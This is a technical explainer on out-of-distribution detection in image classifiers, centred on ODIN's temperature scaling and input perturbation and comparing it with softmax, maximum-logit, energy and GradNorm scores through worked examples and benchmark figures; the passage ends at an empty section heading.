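# Input preprocessing and confidence decomposition for out-of-distribution detection, from ODIN to cosine-based methods

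## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's confidence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier for cats and dogs labels every image as one or the other, even a photograph of an airplane. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the airplane so that a person or another system can deal with it.

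Without a detector, a classifier's failures on unfamiliar inputs go unnoticed. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that keeps making confident diagnoses in cases it should refer to a doctor. The obvious remedy is to distrust the classifier when its confidence is low. This works better than one might expect but is not fully reliable, and the way a classifier computes its confidence explains both.

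### From an image to a probability

An image classifier works in two stages. Many layers of computation first turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector z, which is typically hundreds or thousands of entries long. A final layer then turns z into one raw score per class, the logit. For class k this layer stores a weight vector wₖ and a single number bₖ, the bias, and computes

fₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ

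The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

If the logits for cat, dog and horse are 5, 2 and 1, softmax turns them into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If the cat logit rises to 7, the cat probability rises to 99.1%. The exponential grows so fast that modest differences between logits produce near-certain predictions, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel explained overconfident classifiers.

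Softmax also divides each exponential by their sum, so the probabilities over the known classes sum to one and nothing is left over for "none of these". Subtracting 10 from all three logits, which gives −5, −8 and −9, leaves the 93.6% for cat unchanged. An image that fits "cat" badly and the other classes even worse can therefore get the same confidence as a good picture of a cat.

The features a classifier learns can also make it confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that training a cat-dog classifier only rewards features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that mark a dog, the classifier will confidently label it a dog, however little the two look alike. Even noise can produce confident predictions. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian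 noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

### Length and angle

The logit also has a geometric form, which the later methods rely on:

w·z + b = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ + b

Here ‖w‖ and ‖z‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between them. ‖z‖ is called the feature norm. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that ‖z‖ is the same for every class for any one image, so the class the classifier predicts depends mostly on the angle.

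An invented classifier with two-number feature vectors makes this concrete. Let the weight vector for cat be (2, 0) and for dog (0, 2), with both biases zero. Three images give these results:

| Feature vector z | Length of z | Angle to the cat vector | Cat and dog logits | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 18° | 6 and 2 | 98.2% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | 18° | 3 and 1 | 88.1% |
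| (6, 4) | 7.21 | 34° | 12 and 8 | 98.2% |

For the first image, the cat logit is 2 × 3.16 × cos 18°, or 6. The second vector has the same direction but half the length, which lowers confidence by ten percentage points. The third points much further away from cat but is more than twice as long as the first, and the two effects cancel exactly, so confidence is again 98.2%. Softmax confidence mixes direction and length, so it can't distinguish the first image from the third.

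Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result for ReLU networks, a very common design whose units output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. Under a mild condition on the network, scaling up almost any input makes the probability of some class approach 1. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because real pixels have a maximum brightness, but the effect seems to persist. The team scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then forced the result back into the valid pixel range. A network trained on ten classes of small photographs was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these noise images.

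### A score and a threshold

Each detector discussed here uses a score S(x) and a threshold λ. The score is a single number that is higher for inputs x that look familiar. The detector accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. A common choice of λ lets 95% of ID images pass.

In a 2017 conference paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest candidate for S, the largest softmax probability. This score, called the softmax score or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the baseline in nearly all later work. The method is post-hoc, meaning it needs only an already trained classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

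This score can still help detect unfamiliar images even though noise gets 91%. The probability doesn't have to be accurate, as long as unfamiliar images score lower than familiar ones. If real digits mostly get 99%, then a score of 91% suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

Other quantities can replace the softmax score. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the Mahalanobis detector. It averages the training feature vectors of each class and scores an input by how close its feature vector is to the nearest average. The distance is measured relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction, using one estimate of that spread for all classes.

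### AUROC and FPR95

Two measures recur in almost every experiment. Here are ten invented scores, five from ID images and five from OOD images:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.96, 0.82, 0.71, 0.55, 0.41 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. The five ID scores and five OOD scores form 25 pairs. The ID scores 0.99 and 0.97 are higher than all five OOD scores, 0.94 and 0.88 exceed four each, and 0.60 exceeds two. The ID score is therefore higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

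FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, reaching 95% requires accepting all of them, which means the threshold must drop to 0.60. Three of the five OOD scores lie above that, so FPR95 is 60%. Some papers report the complement, TNR@TPR95, which is 40% here.

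AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts when a single image's score changes, because FPR95 depends heavily on the least confident ID images. If the lowest ID score were 0.85 instead of 0.60, AUROC would rise from 80% to 88% and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%.

Papers also differ in which images they count as positives, so their figures may not be directly comparable. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, uses the definition above, with ID images as the positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark, treats OOD images as the positives, so its figure is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the amended scores, this gives 60% instead of 20%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

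### New classes and new styles

An input can come from a different distribution in two ways. In semantic shift, it belongs to a class absent from training, as when the cat-dog classifier receives a photograph of an airplane. In covariate shift, it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples, as when the same classifier, trained on photographs, receives a pencil sketch of a cat. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) call covariate shift "non-semantic shift" and illustrate both kinds with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same object classes in several styles.

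None of the classifier's labels is correct for the airplane. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the sketch, which does have a correct label. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work aims to detect only inputs from new classes.

### The recurring datasets

Experimenters rarely collect unfamiliar images themselves. They train on one public dataset and borrow another as the OOD set. These six appear again and again:

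- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, tiny color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and size, with 100 classes.
- TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 10,000 test images, which Liang and colleagues either cropped or shrank to CIFAR's size.
- LSUN consists of photographs of scenes, with 10,000 test images of ten kinds, again in a cropped and a resized version.
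- SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Benchmarks further divide OOD sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training images, and far-OOD, which resemble them only remotely. Papers define these categories differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of OpenOOD v1.5, near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have obvious covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) separates them by how much the new classes differ in meaning from the training classes.

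For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD, since these also show distinct objects. They count digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures and scenes as far-OOD. A high far-OOD score on this benchmark is hard to interpret, because the detector may have responded to the new class or only to the images' different appearance.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the OOD sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how poorly existing detectors did on them. This grouping more or less guarantees their finding that near-OOD is harder on ImageNet.

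### How well the softmax score does

The softmax score worked fairly well in the original experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The MNIST classifier that was 91% confident about noise still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. It did worse on typeface letters, which look more like handwritten digits than noise does, with an AUROC of 85% and an average confidence of 92% on the letters.

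A detector with an AUROC in the 80s can still be nearly useless at a strict threshold. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on SVHN house-number images. Using confidence to tell the two datasets apart gave an AUROC of 85%. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted 78.3% of the SVHN images.

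The softmax baseline is still competitive with newer scores on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues compared twenty post-hoc methods on a 200-class version of ImageNet, and only one, a rescaled softmax, beat the plain softmax score, by 83.7% to 83.3%. The gap was larger for far-OOD images on the full ImageNet, where the softmax score reached 85.2% and the best post-hoc method 95.7%. Far-OOD images can also be harder to detect than near-OOD ones. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the softmax score reached 80.3% on near-OOD images and 77.8% on far-OOD images.

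Probably no score computed from the same features can eliminate all of the remaining error. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on dogs. The feature vectors of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

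In 2017, the softmax baseline left more room for improvement on some classifiers than on others. Liang and colleagues measured it on DenseNet, a standard network design, with TinyImageNet as the OOD set. At the 95% threshold, the softmax score wrongly accepted 34.7% of the cropped images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, and 82.2% of the resized images when the network was trained on CIFAR-100. Liang and colleagues designed ODIN to reduce these error rates without changing the trained network.

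## How a high temperature changes which inputs look confident

ODIN modifies the softmax score by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, and by slightly changing the input's pixels before scoring it. Temperature scaling also works without the pixel changes. It adds almost no computation and can change which images appear in-distribution.

For a classifier with N classes, Liang and colleagues define the temperature-scaled probability of class i as

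Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

The detection score is the largest of these N probabilities. The network trains at T = 1, which gives the ordinary softmax, and ODIN raises T afterwards, usually to 1,000. Raising T doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

As T grows, every score falls toward 1/N. This drop alone would not change AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on how the scores rank the images. A high temperature can improve them only because it also changes the ranking.

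### How the order reverses

Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks receives two images. A photograph of a dog gets the logits 10, 8 and 0, because the dog looks somewhat like a cat. An unfamiliar image gets 5, 1 and 1. Their scores at four temperatures are:

| Temperature | Dog photograph (10, 8, 0) | Unfamiliar image (5, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.554 | 0.527 |
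| 1,000 | 0.33467 | 0.33422 |

With the ordinary softmax, the unfamiliar image gets a higher confidence score than the dog. The dog scores higher at every temperature above about 3.3. At T = 1,000 the two scores differ by less than 0.0005, but a threshold between them still separates the images.

The reversal comes from how softmax weighs the gaps between logits. At T = 1, the dog's probability is about 7 times the cat's and 22,000 times the truck's. The cat therefore accounts for nearly all of the doubt about the dog photograph, and lowering the truck logit from 0 to −10 would make no visible difference. At T = 1,000, the exponentials are almost linear, so the truck's gap of 10 counts five times as much as the cat's gap of 2. The ordinary softmax score mostly reflects the smallest gaps between the predicted class and the others, while the high-temperature score reflects the average gap to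 all the other classes.

With only two classes, there is a single gap between logits, so every temperature ranks the inputs in the same order. Temperature can therefore affect detection only when there are at least three classes.

### Familiar images with close competitors

The invented dog photograph follows a real example. Liang and colleagues plotted the ten logits that a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 produced for a picture of a dog. The "dog" logit was the largest, the "cat" logit was close behind, and the vehicle logits were far below. For a cropped TinyImageNet picture, which was OOD, one logit was large and the others were all close together. Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because only some training classes share features. A dog shares many features with cats and few with trucks, whereas an unfamiliar object may have no particular relation to any of the losing classes.

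Classifiers with many classes have more of these close competitors. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that several ImageNet classes closely resemble others. A network may split its probability between similar classes and give an in-distribution image low confidence because its exact class is hard to determine. A detector that uses the softmax score will then flag the image as OOD.

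Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, proved that any temperature above 1 works against this error. They studied text classifiers that sort users' requests to a dialogue system by intent. According to their theorem, if two inputs have the same softmax score at T = 1, the one whose logits are more uneven, excluding the largest, gets at least as high a score at every T above 1.

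For example, one image might have class probabilities of 80%, 19.9% and 0.1%, and another 80%, 10% and 10%. Setting T = 2 replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its square root. The top probabilities become 65.2% and 58.6%, so the image with one strong competing class now has the higher confidence. The proof relies on the fact that, for a fixed total, a sum of roots is largest when the parts are equal. The remaining probabilities must be more uneven in a strict sense, because a larger variance alone doesn't guarantee the result.

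The theorem is only about arithmetic, so it helps detection only if familiar inputs have more uneven logits than unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues report this as a common observation but do not prove it.

### The expansion behind ODIN's explanation

Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a few simple terms. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

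S = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ/T)

When T is much larger than the gaps, exp(−Δᵢ/T) is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²). Adding this up over all N classes gives

S ≈ 1 / [N − (N−1)U₁/T + (N−1)U₂/(2T²)]

where U₁ is the average gap between the largest logit and the other N − 1 logits, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. A larger U₁ raises the score and a larger U₂ lowers it. Images therefore rank roughly by

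U₁ − U₂/(2T)

In the example, the dog photograph has U₁ = 6 and U₂ = 52, and the unfamiliar image has U₁ = 4 and U₂ = 16. At T = 1,000, the U₂ term is only 0.026 for the dog and 0.008 for the other image, so the dog photograph gets the higher confidence score because its U₁ is larger.

U₂ equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, so if two images have the same U₁, the one whose losing logits are more spread out has the larger U₂. The dog's U₂ of 52 is the sum of 36 from the squared average and 16 from the variance. The unfamiliar image's variance is zero.

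Liang and colleagues measured both quantities on networks trained on CIFAR-10. ID images tended to have a larger U₁ than OOD images, which helps detection. Among images with equal U₁, ID images also had a larger U₂ on average, which hurts detection because U₂ lowers their score. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term and removes the penalty.

This explanation is reliable at high temperatures but only suggestive at T = 1, where the gaps are not small compared with T and the approximation breaks down. The approximation can be far off even at moderate temperatures. For the two example images, it predicts that the order reverses at T = 9, but the exact formula gives about 3.3. The theorem by Zhou and colleagues doesn't use the approximation, so it more firmly supports the claim that the ordinary softmax underrates images with close competitors.

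### What the score becomes at very high temperatures

The ranking at very high T can be worked out exactly. Since 1/S is the sum of exp(−Δᵢ/T) over all N classes,

T(N − 1/S) = Σᵢ T[1 − exp(−Δᵢ/T)]

As T grows, each term on the right approaches Δᵢ. The whole sum approaches the total of the gaps, which equals N times the largest logit minus the sum of all the logits. In other words,

T(N − 1/S) → N × (maximum logit − mean logit)

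At any fixed T, the left-hand side rises whenever S rises, so it ranks images in the same order as S. At very high temperatures, ODIN's score therefore ranks images by the largest logit minus the mean logit, which is 4 for the dog photograph and 2.67 for the unfamiliar image.

Liang and colleagues used the same limit to prove that, without input perturbation, the detector's error rate at the 95% threshold approaches a constant as T goes to infinity, so further increases in T eventually stop mattering. The constant depends on how U₁ is distributed over ID and OOD images. The proof doesn't show that this constant is lower than the error rate at T = 1. Whether it is lower depends on the measured patterns in U₁ and U₂, and the result could differ for another network or set of OOD images.

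### The maximum logit and the energy score

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a large T as turning the softmax score back into a quantity in logit space. Two other detection scores use the logits without any detour through a high temperature. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit itself. Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score in 2020, which in the version where higher means more familiar is

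E(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the logarithm of the ordinary softmax score, so it is always slightly above the maximum logit. High logits for other classes raise the energy score but lower softmax confidence.

Neither score is quite the same as ODIN's limit. Adding 6 to every logit of the unfamiliar image, which gives (11, 7, 7), brings out the difference:

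| Logits | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 1,000 | Maximum minus mean | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | 0.881 | 0.33467 | 4.00 | 10 | 10.13 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 0.965 | 0.33422 | 2.67 | 5 | 5.04 |
| (11, 7, 7) | 0.965 | 0.33422 | 2.67 | 11 | 11.04 |

Adding 6 to every logit of the image leaves its softmax scores unchanged but raises its maximum logit and energy score by 6 each, so both now rank it above the dog image.

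In practice the three scores may differ less than this. With the standard softmax training loss, the gradient-descent updates to the classes' weight vectors add up to zero. Weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights, also shrinks the sum of the random starting weights. If the weight vectors add up to nearly zero, the mean logit hardly varies between images, and subtracting it barely changes the ranking.

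Some results fit this. On a dataset of user requests covering 150 intents, Zhou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 95.7% for the softmax score. The maximum logit, the energy score and their version of ODIN all had AUROCs between 96.0% and 96.1%.

The benefit of using raw logits varies widely with the data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, and tested it on five OOD sets. Using the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of the gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types absent from training, which are closer to what a real detector would face, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was 0.14 percentage points.

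### Tests of temperature alone

ODIN's main results combine temperature with input perturbation, but Liang and colleagues also tested temperature separately. They varied T on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet and two Wide ResNets, without perturbing the inputs. Detection improved as T rose, then levelled off above about T = 100, as the limit predicts.

Some of the main results also show the effect of temperature alone, because the tuning procedure chose a perturbation of zero. This happened for all three CIFAR-10 networks when the OOD images were cropped LSUN scenes:

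| Network | FPR95, softmax score | FPR95, T = 1,000 | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 39.3% | 8.7% | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 35.0% | 21.8% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 34.6% | 23.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

The large DenseNet gain may not be typical, because it comes from cases where temperature worked so well that perturbation added nothing. On MNIST digits, where ODIN also ran without perturbation, FPR95 for typeface letters fell only from 10.3% to 8.7%.

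In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) later tested ODIN on ImageNet, with larger images and more classes. They set T = 1,000 and omitted perturbation, which had not improved their results. Averaged over four OOD sets (plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures), the AUROC rose from 79.3% with the softmax score to 82.6% on a ResNet, and from 82.1% to 87.0% on a DenseNet. The energy score did slightly better on both, at 82.7% and 87.3%. FPR95 on the ResNet fell only from 77.0% to 73.0%, so the detector still accepted most OOD images.

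Liang and colleagues chose the temperature T from ten values between 1 and 1,000, and their usual choice, 1,000, was the largest available. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benefit on text came soon after T rose above 1, and they dispute the advice to make T very large. Even so, 1,000 remains a standard setting, and *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses it without tuning. Other researchers avoid choosing a temperature by working with the logits directly. For example, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds its LogitGap score from the sorted logits.

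### Why this is different from calibration

Temperature scaling is better known as a way to improve calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The most common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all logits by one fixed number. Joy, Pinto and colleagues write in *Sample-Dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that this typically improves calibration on average over a test set.

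Calibration requires a much lower temperature than ODIN uses, as Huang and colleagues note, because it has to produce accurate probabilities and ODIN does not. If a ten-class classifier gives an image a maximum logit 10 above the mean, the image's score at T = 1,000 is about 0.101. Interpreted as a probability, that score would imply that the classifier was barely better than guessing, even if it was almost certainly right.

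A temperature that makes probabilities accurate does not necessarily make a good detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. On average, the softmax score ranked low both with a calibration temperature and without one.

### When a high temperature doesn't help

ODIN's explanation relies on unfamiliar images having no second or third class with a logit close to the largest, which may not hold when the new classes resemble the old ones. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. An image of an apple, a training class, and one of a red pepper, a held-out class, produced similar logits. Both had second and third logits close to the largest, so the spread of the remaining logits didn't distinguish the two. For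 these 20 classes, tuning gave T = 1 on all three networks, but the perturbation was tuned at the same time, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

A high temperature can also damage detection when a different score uses the softmax probabilities. Huang and colleagues tested this on their own detector, GradNorm. It computes how strongly the final layer's weights would respond to a step that changes how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform. For a feature vector z and temperature-scaled probabilities pⱼ, the score works out to

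(1/(NT)) × Σᵢ|zᵢ| × Σⱼ|1 − N·pⱼ|

The first sum measures the size of the feature vector, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Huang and colleagues tried 15 temperatures on the ImageNet ResNet. These are the AUROC figures for five of them:

| Temperature | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 74.5% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
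| 1 | 90.3% | 89.0% | 84.8% | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 87.5% | 78.0% | 86.1% |
| 8 | 76.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% | 67.5% | 78.8% |
| 1,024 | 73.7% | 86.1% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 76.8% |

T = 1 was the best setting on average, only just ahead of T = 2, which did better on both sets of scenes. At T = 1,024, the average was nearly ten points lower.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the probabilities becoming almost uniform, which drives the second sum toward zero. Shrinking alone can't fully explain the decline, because reducing every image's sum by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. At high T, the second sum becomes proportional to the total distance of all the logits from their mean. The ranking therefore settles into a new order, as ODIN's does, and the average AUROC levels off at about 77% instead of falling to 50%. At very low T, the predicted class takes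 all the probability and the second sum is the same for every image. The ranking then depends only on the size of the feature vector, which reached 74.7% on its own.

GradNorm works best at T = 1, which doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues because GradNorm is a different score from ODIN's. But it does show that a high temperature doesn't improve every detector. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a score that combines features, logits and softmax probabilities. With two networks on CIFAR-100, raising the temperature from a low value improved detection at first, but raising it further made detection worse.

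### A different temperature for each input

All of these methods use one temperature for every image. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2023) argue in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* that the best temperature can differ between inputs. Their method, anchoring, estimates a suitable temperature for each input. It requires training the network in a special way, so it isn't post-hoc.

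*ATS* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues, 2024) adapts the temperature to each input without retraining. It computes an adjustment from the network's earlier layers and combines it with the logits. These layers contain statistical information that is lost by the time the network computes its final features, so the adjustment can supply evidence that the logits lack. Other logit-based detectors can use the same adjustment.

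An input-dependent temperature is a bigger change than it may seem. When one high T applies to every image, its exact value hardly matters, because the ranking has already settled. If each image has its own high temperature T(x), the score is approximately

1/N + (maximum logit − mean logit) / (N × T(x))

Doubling T(x) for one image then has the same effect on its rank as halving the distance between its maximum and mean logits. The temperature also provides evidence about whether the image is familiar, so the detector depends on how well the method estimates T(x). Hsu and colleagues note that the learned divisor in Generalized ODIN can also be viewed as an input-dependent temperature, although they conclude from their experiments that it does more than scale the logits.

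## Perturbing the input to separate familiar from unfamiliar images

ODIN also changes the image itself before scoring it, shifting every pixel value slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. Liang and colleagues found that this tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later moved the pixels in the opposite direction and also improved detection, mainly on small images. The temperature explains part of this apparent contradiction.

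### ODIN's procedure

ODIN scores an image x in five steps:

1. The classifier processes x, and ODIN notes the predicted class ŷ.
2. ODIN computes the gradient of log S(x; T), the logarithm of the temperature-scaled softmax score, with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which log S would change if that value rose.
3. ODIN moves each pixel value by the same small amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
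4. The classifier processes the changed image x̃, and the largest temperature-scaled probability becomes the detection score.
5. The detector accepts the image as ID if this score is above the threshold.

As a formula, step 3 is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN computes the gradient with backpropagation, the procedure that computes weight updates during training, but applies it to the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. It uses the predicted class, so it doesn't need the true label. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier labels the original version, so the perturbation doesn't affect classification accuracy.

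ODIN's input perturbation comes from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a wrong prediction. ODIN takes a step of the same form as a standard attack, but it raises the probability of the class the network already predicts instead of lowering the probability of the true class.

The extra passes through the network increase running time and memory use. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) found that ODIN on a DenseNet needed about three times the running time and twice the memory of the plain softmax score. The perturbation can also be used before computing other scores. *VMF-GOS* (2026), a method for training sets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, combines it with an energy score.

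### How much the score rises

For a small step, the change in log S is roughly each gradient entry multiplied by the movement of its pixel value, summed over all pixel values. If the gradient entry is gᵢ, the pixel value moves by ε sign(gᵢ) and contributes ε|gᵢ|. The total is

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last term contains the 1-norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Two invented images with three pixel values each show the effect at ε = 0.01:

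| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Gradient of log S | (0.5, −2, 1.5) | (0.1, −0.4, 0.5) |
| 1-norm | 4 | 1 |
| Rise in log S | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Score after | 0.624 | 0.606 |

A threshold of 0.61 separates the images after the step, though no threshold could before it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so many tiny slopes can add up to a noticeable change in the score. The step is too small to see. Liang and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.0014 for their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, which is about a third of one brightness level in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

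The perturbation helps only if in-distribution (ID) images have larger gradients than out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Liang and colleagues measured the gradient's 1-norm on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet at T = 1,000 and found that it tended to be larger for ID images than for most of the OOD sets. Among images with the same softmax score, it was also larger on average for ID images, and this second pattern held at T = 1 too. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either pattern, so other networks may not show them.

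### The 2017 results

The original experiments used the DenseNet and the two Wide ResNets, each trained once on CIFAR-10 and once on CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from TinyImageNet, LSUN, a further set of scene photographs called iSUN, and two kinds of random noise. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 of its images. These are some of the FPR95 figures, with the softmax score first and ODIN second:

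| Network and training set | TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | iSUN | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% → 4.3% | 40.8% → 7.5% | 37.2% → 6.3% | 12.3% → 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% → 23.4% | 45.6% → 25.5% | 40.6% → 21.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% → 36.7% | 62.3% → 49.1% | 58.6% → 41.0% | 21.8% → 0.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% → 17.3% | 82.2% → 44.3% | 84.8% → 49.5% | 95.4% → 0.2% |
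| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% → 43.9% | 79.2% → 55.9% | 82.7% → 57.3% | 99.2% → 1.0% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4, CIFAR-100 | 66.9% → 43.3% | 78.1% → 55.1% | 79.5% → 52.9% | 77.2% → 3.1% |

ODIN's best-known result, on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, is also one of its most favorable. The share of OOD images accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. On the same test with Wide ResNet-28-10, ODIN still accepted 23.4% of the OOD images, and AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. The Wide ResNet was the more accurate classifier, with a test error of 3.7% against 4.8% for the DenseNet, so a better classifier didn't bring a larger gain.

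ODIN helped little when the unfamiliar images came from the same collection as the training images. With 80 CIFAR-100 classes used for training and the other 20 as OOD, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the DenseNet, from 80.4% to 78.3% on Wide ResNet-28-10, and from 82.4% to 78.4% on Wide ResNet-40-4. AUROC rose by little more than one point on each. On cropped TinyImageNet, the same DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 72.9% to 22.7%, so the networks themselves were not the problem.

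The tuned perturbations for the held-out classes were also very small, at 0.0002 on the DenseNet compared with 0.002 for cropped TinyImageNet. Larger perturbations evidently gave no further benefit.

The difference seems to track how dissimilar the image collections are. Liang and colleagues measured this dissimilarity with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of data. The distance from the 80 training classes was 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet, 0.095 for resized TinyImageNet and 0.057 for the 20 held-out classes. Cropped images often show only a fragment of a scene, which makes them look unlike CIFAR images whatever they depict.

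Two further tests paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images it accepted from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the datasets swapped, the share fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

### What the perturbation adds to the temperature

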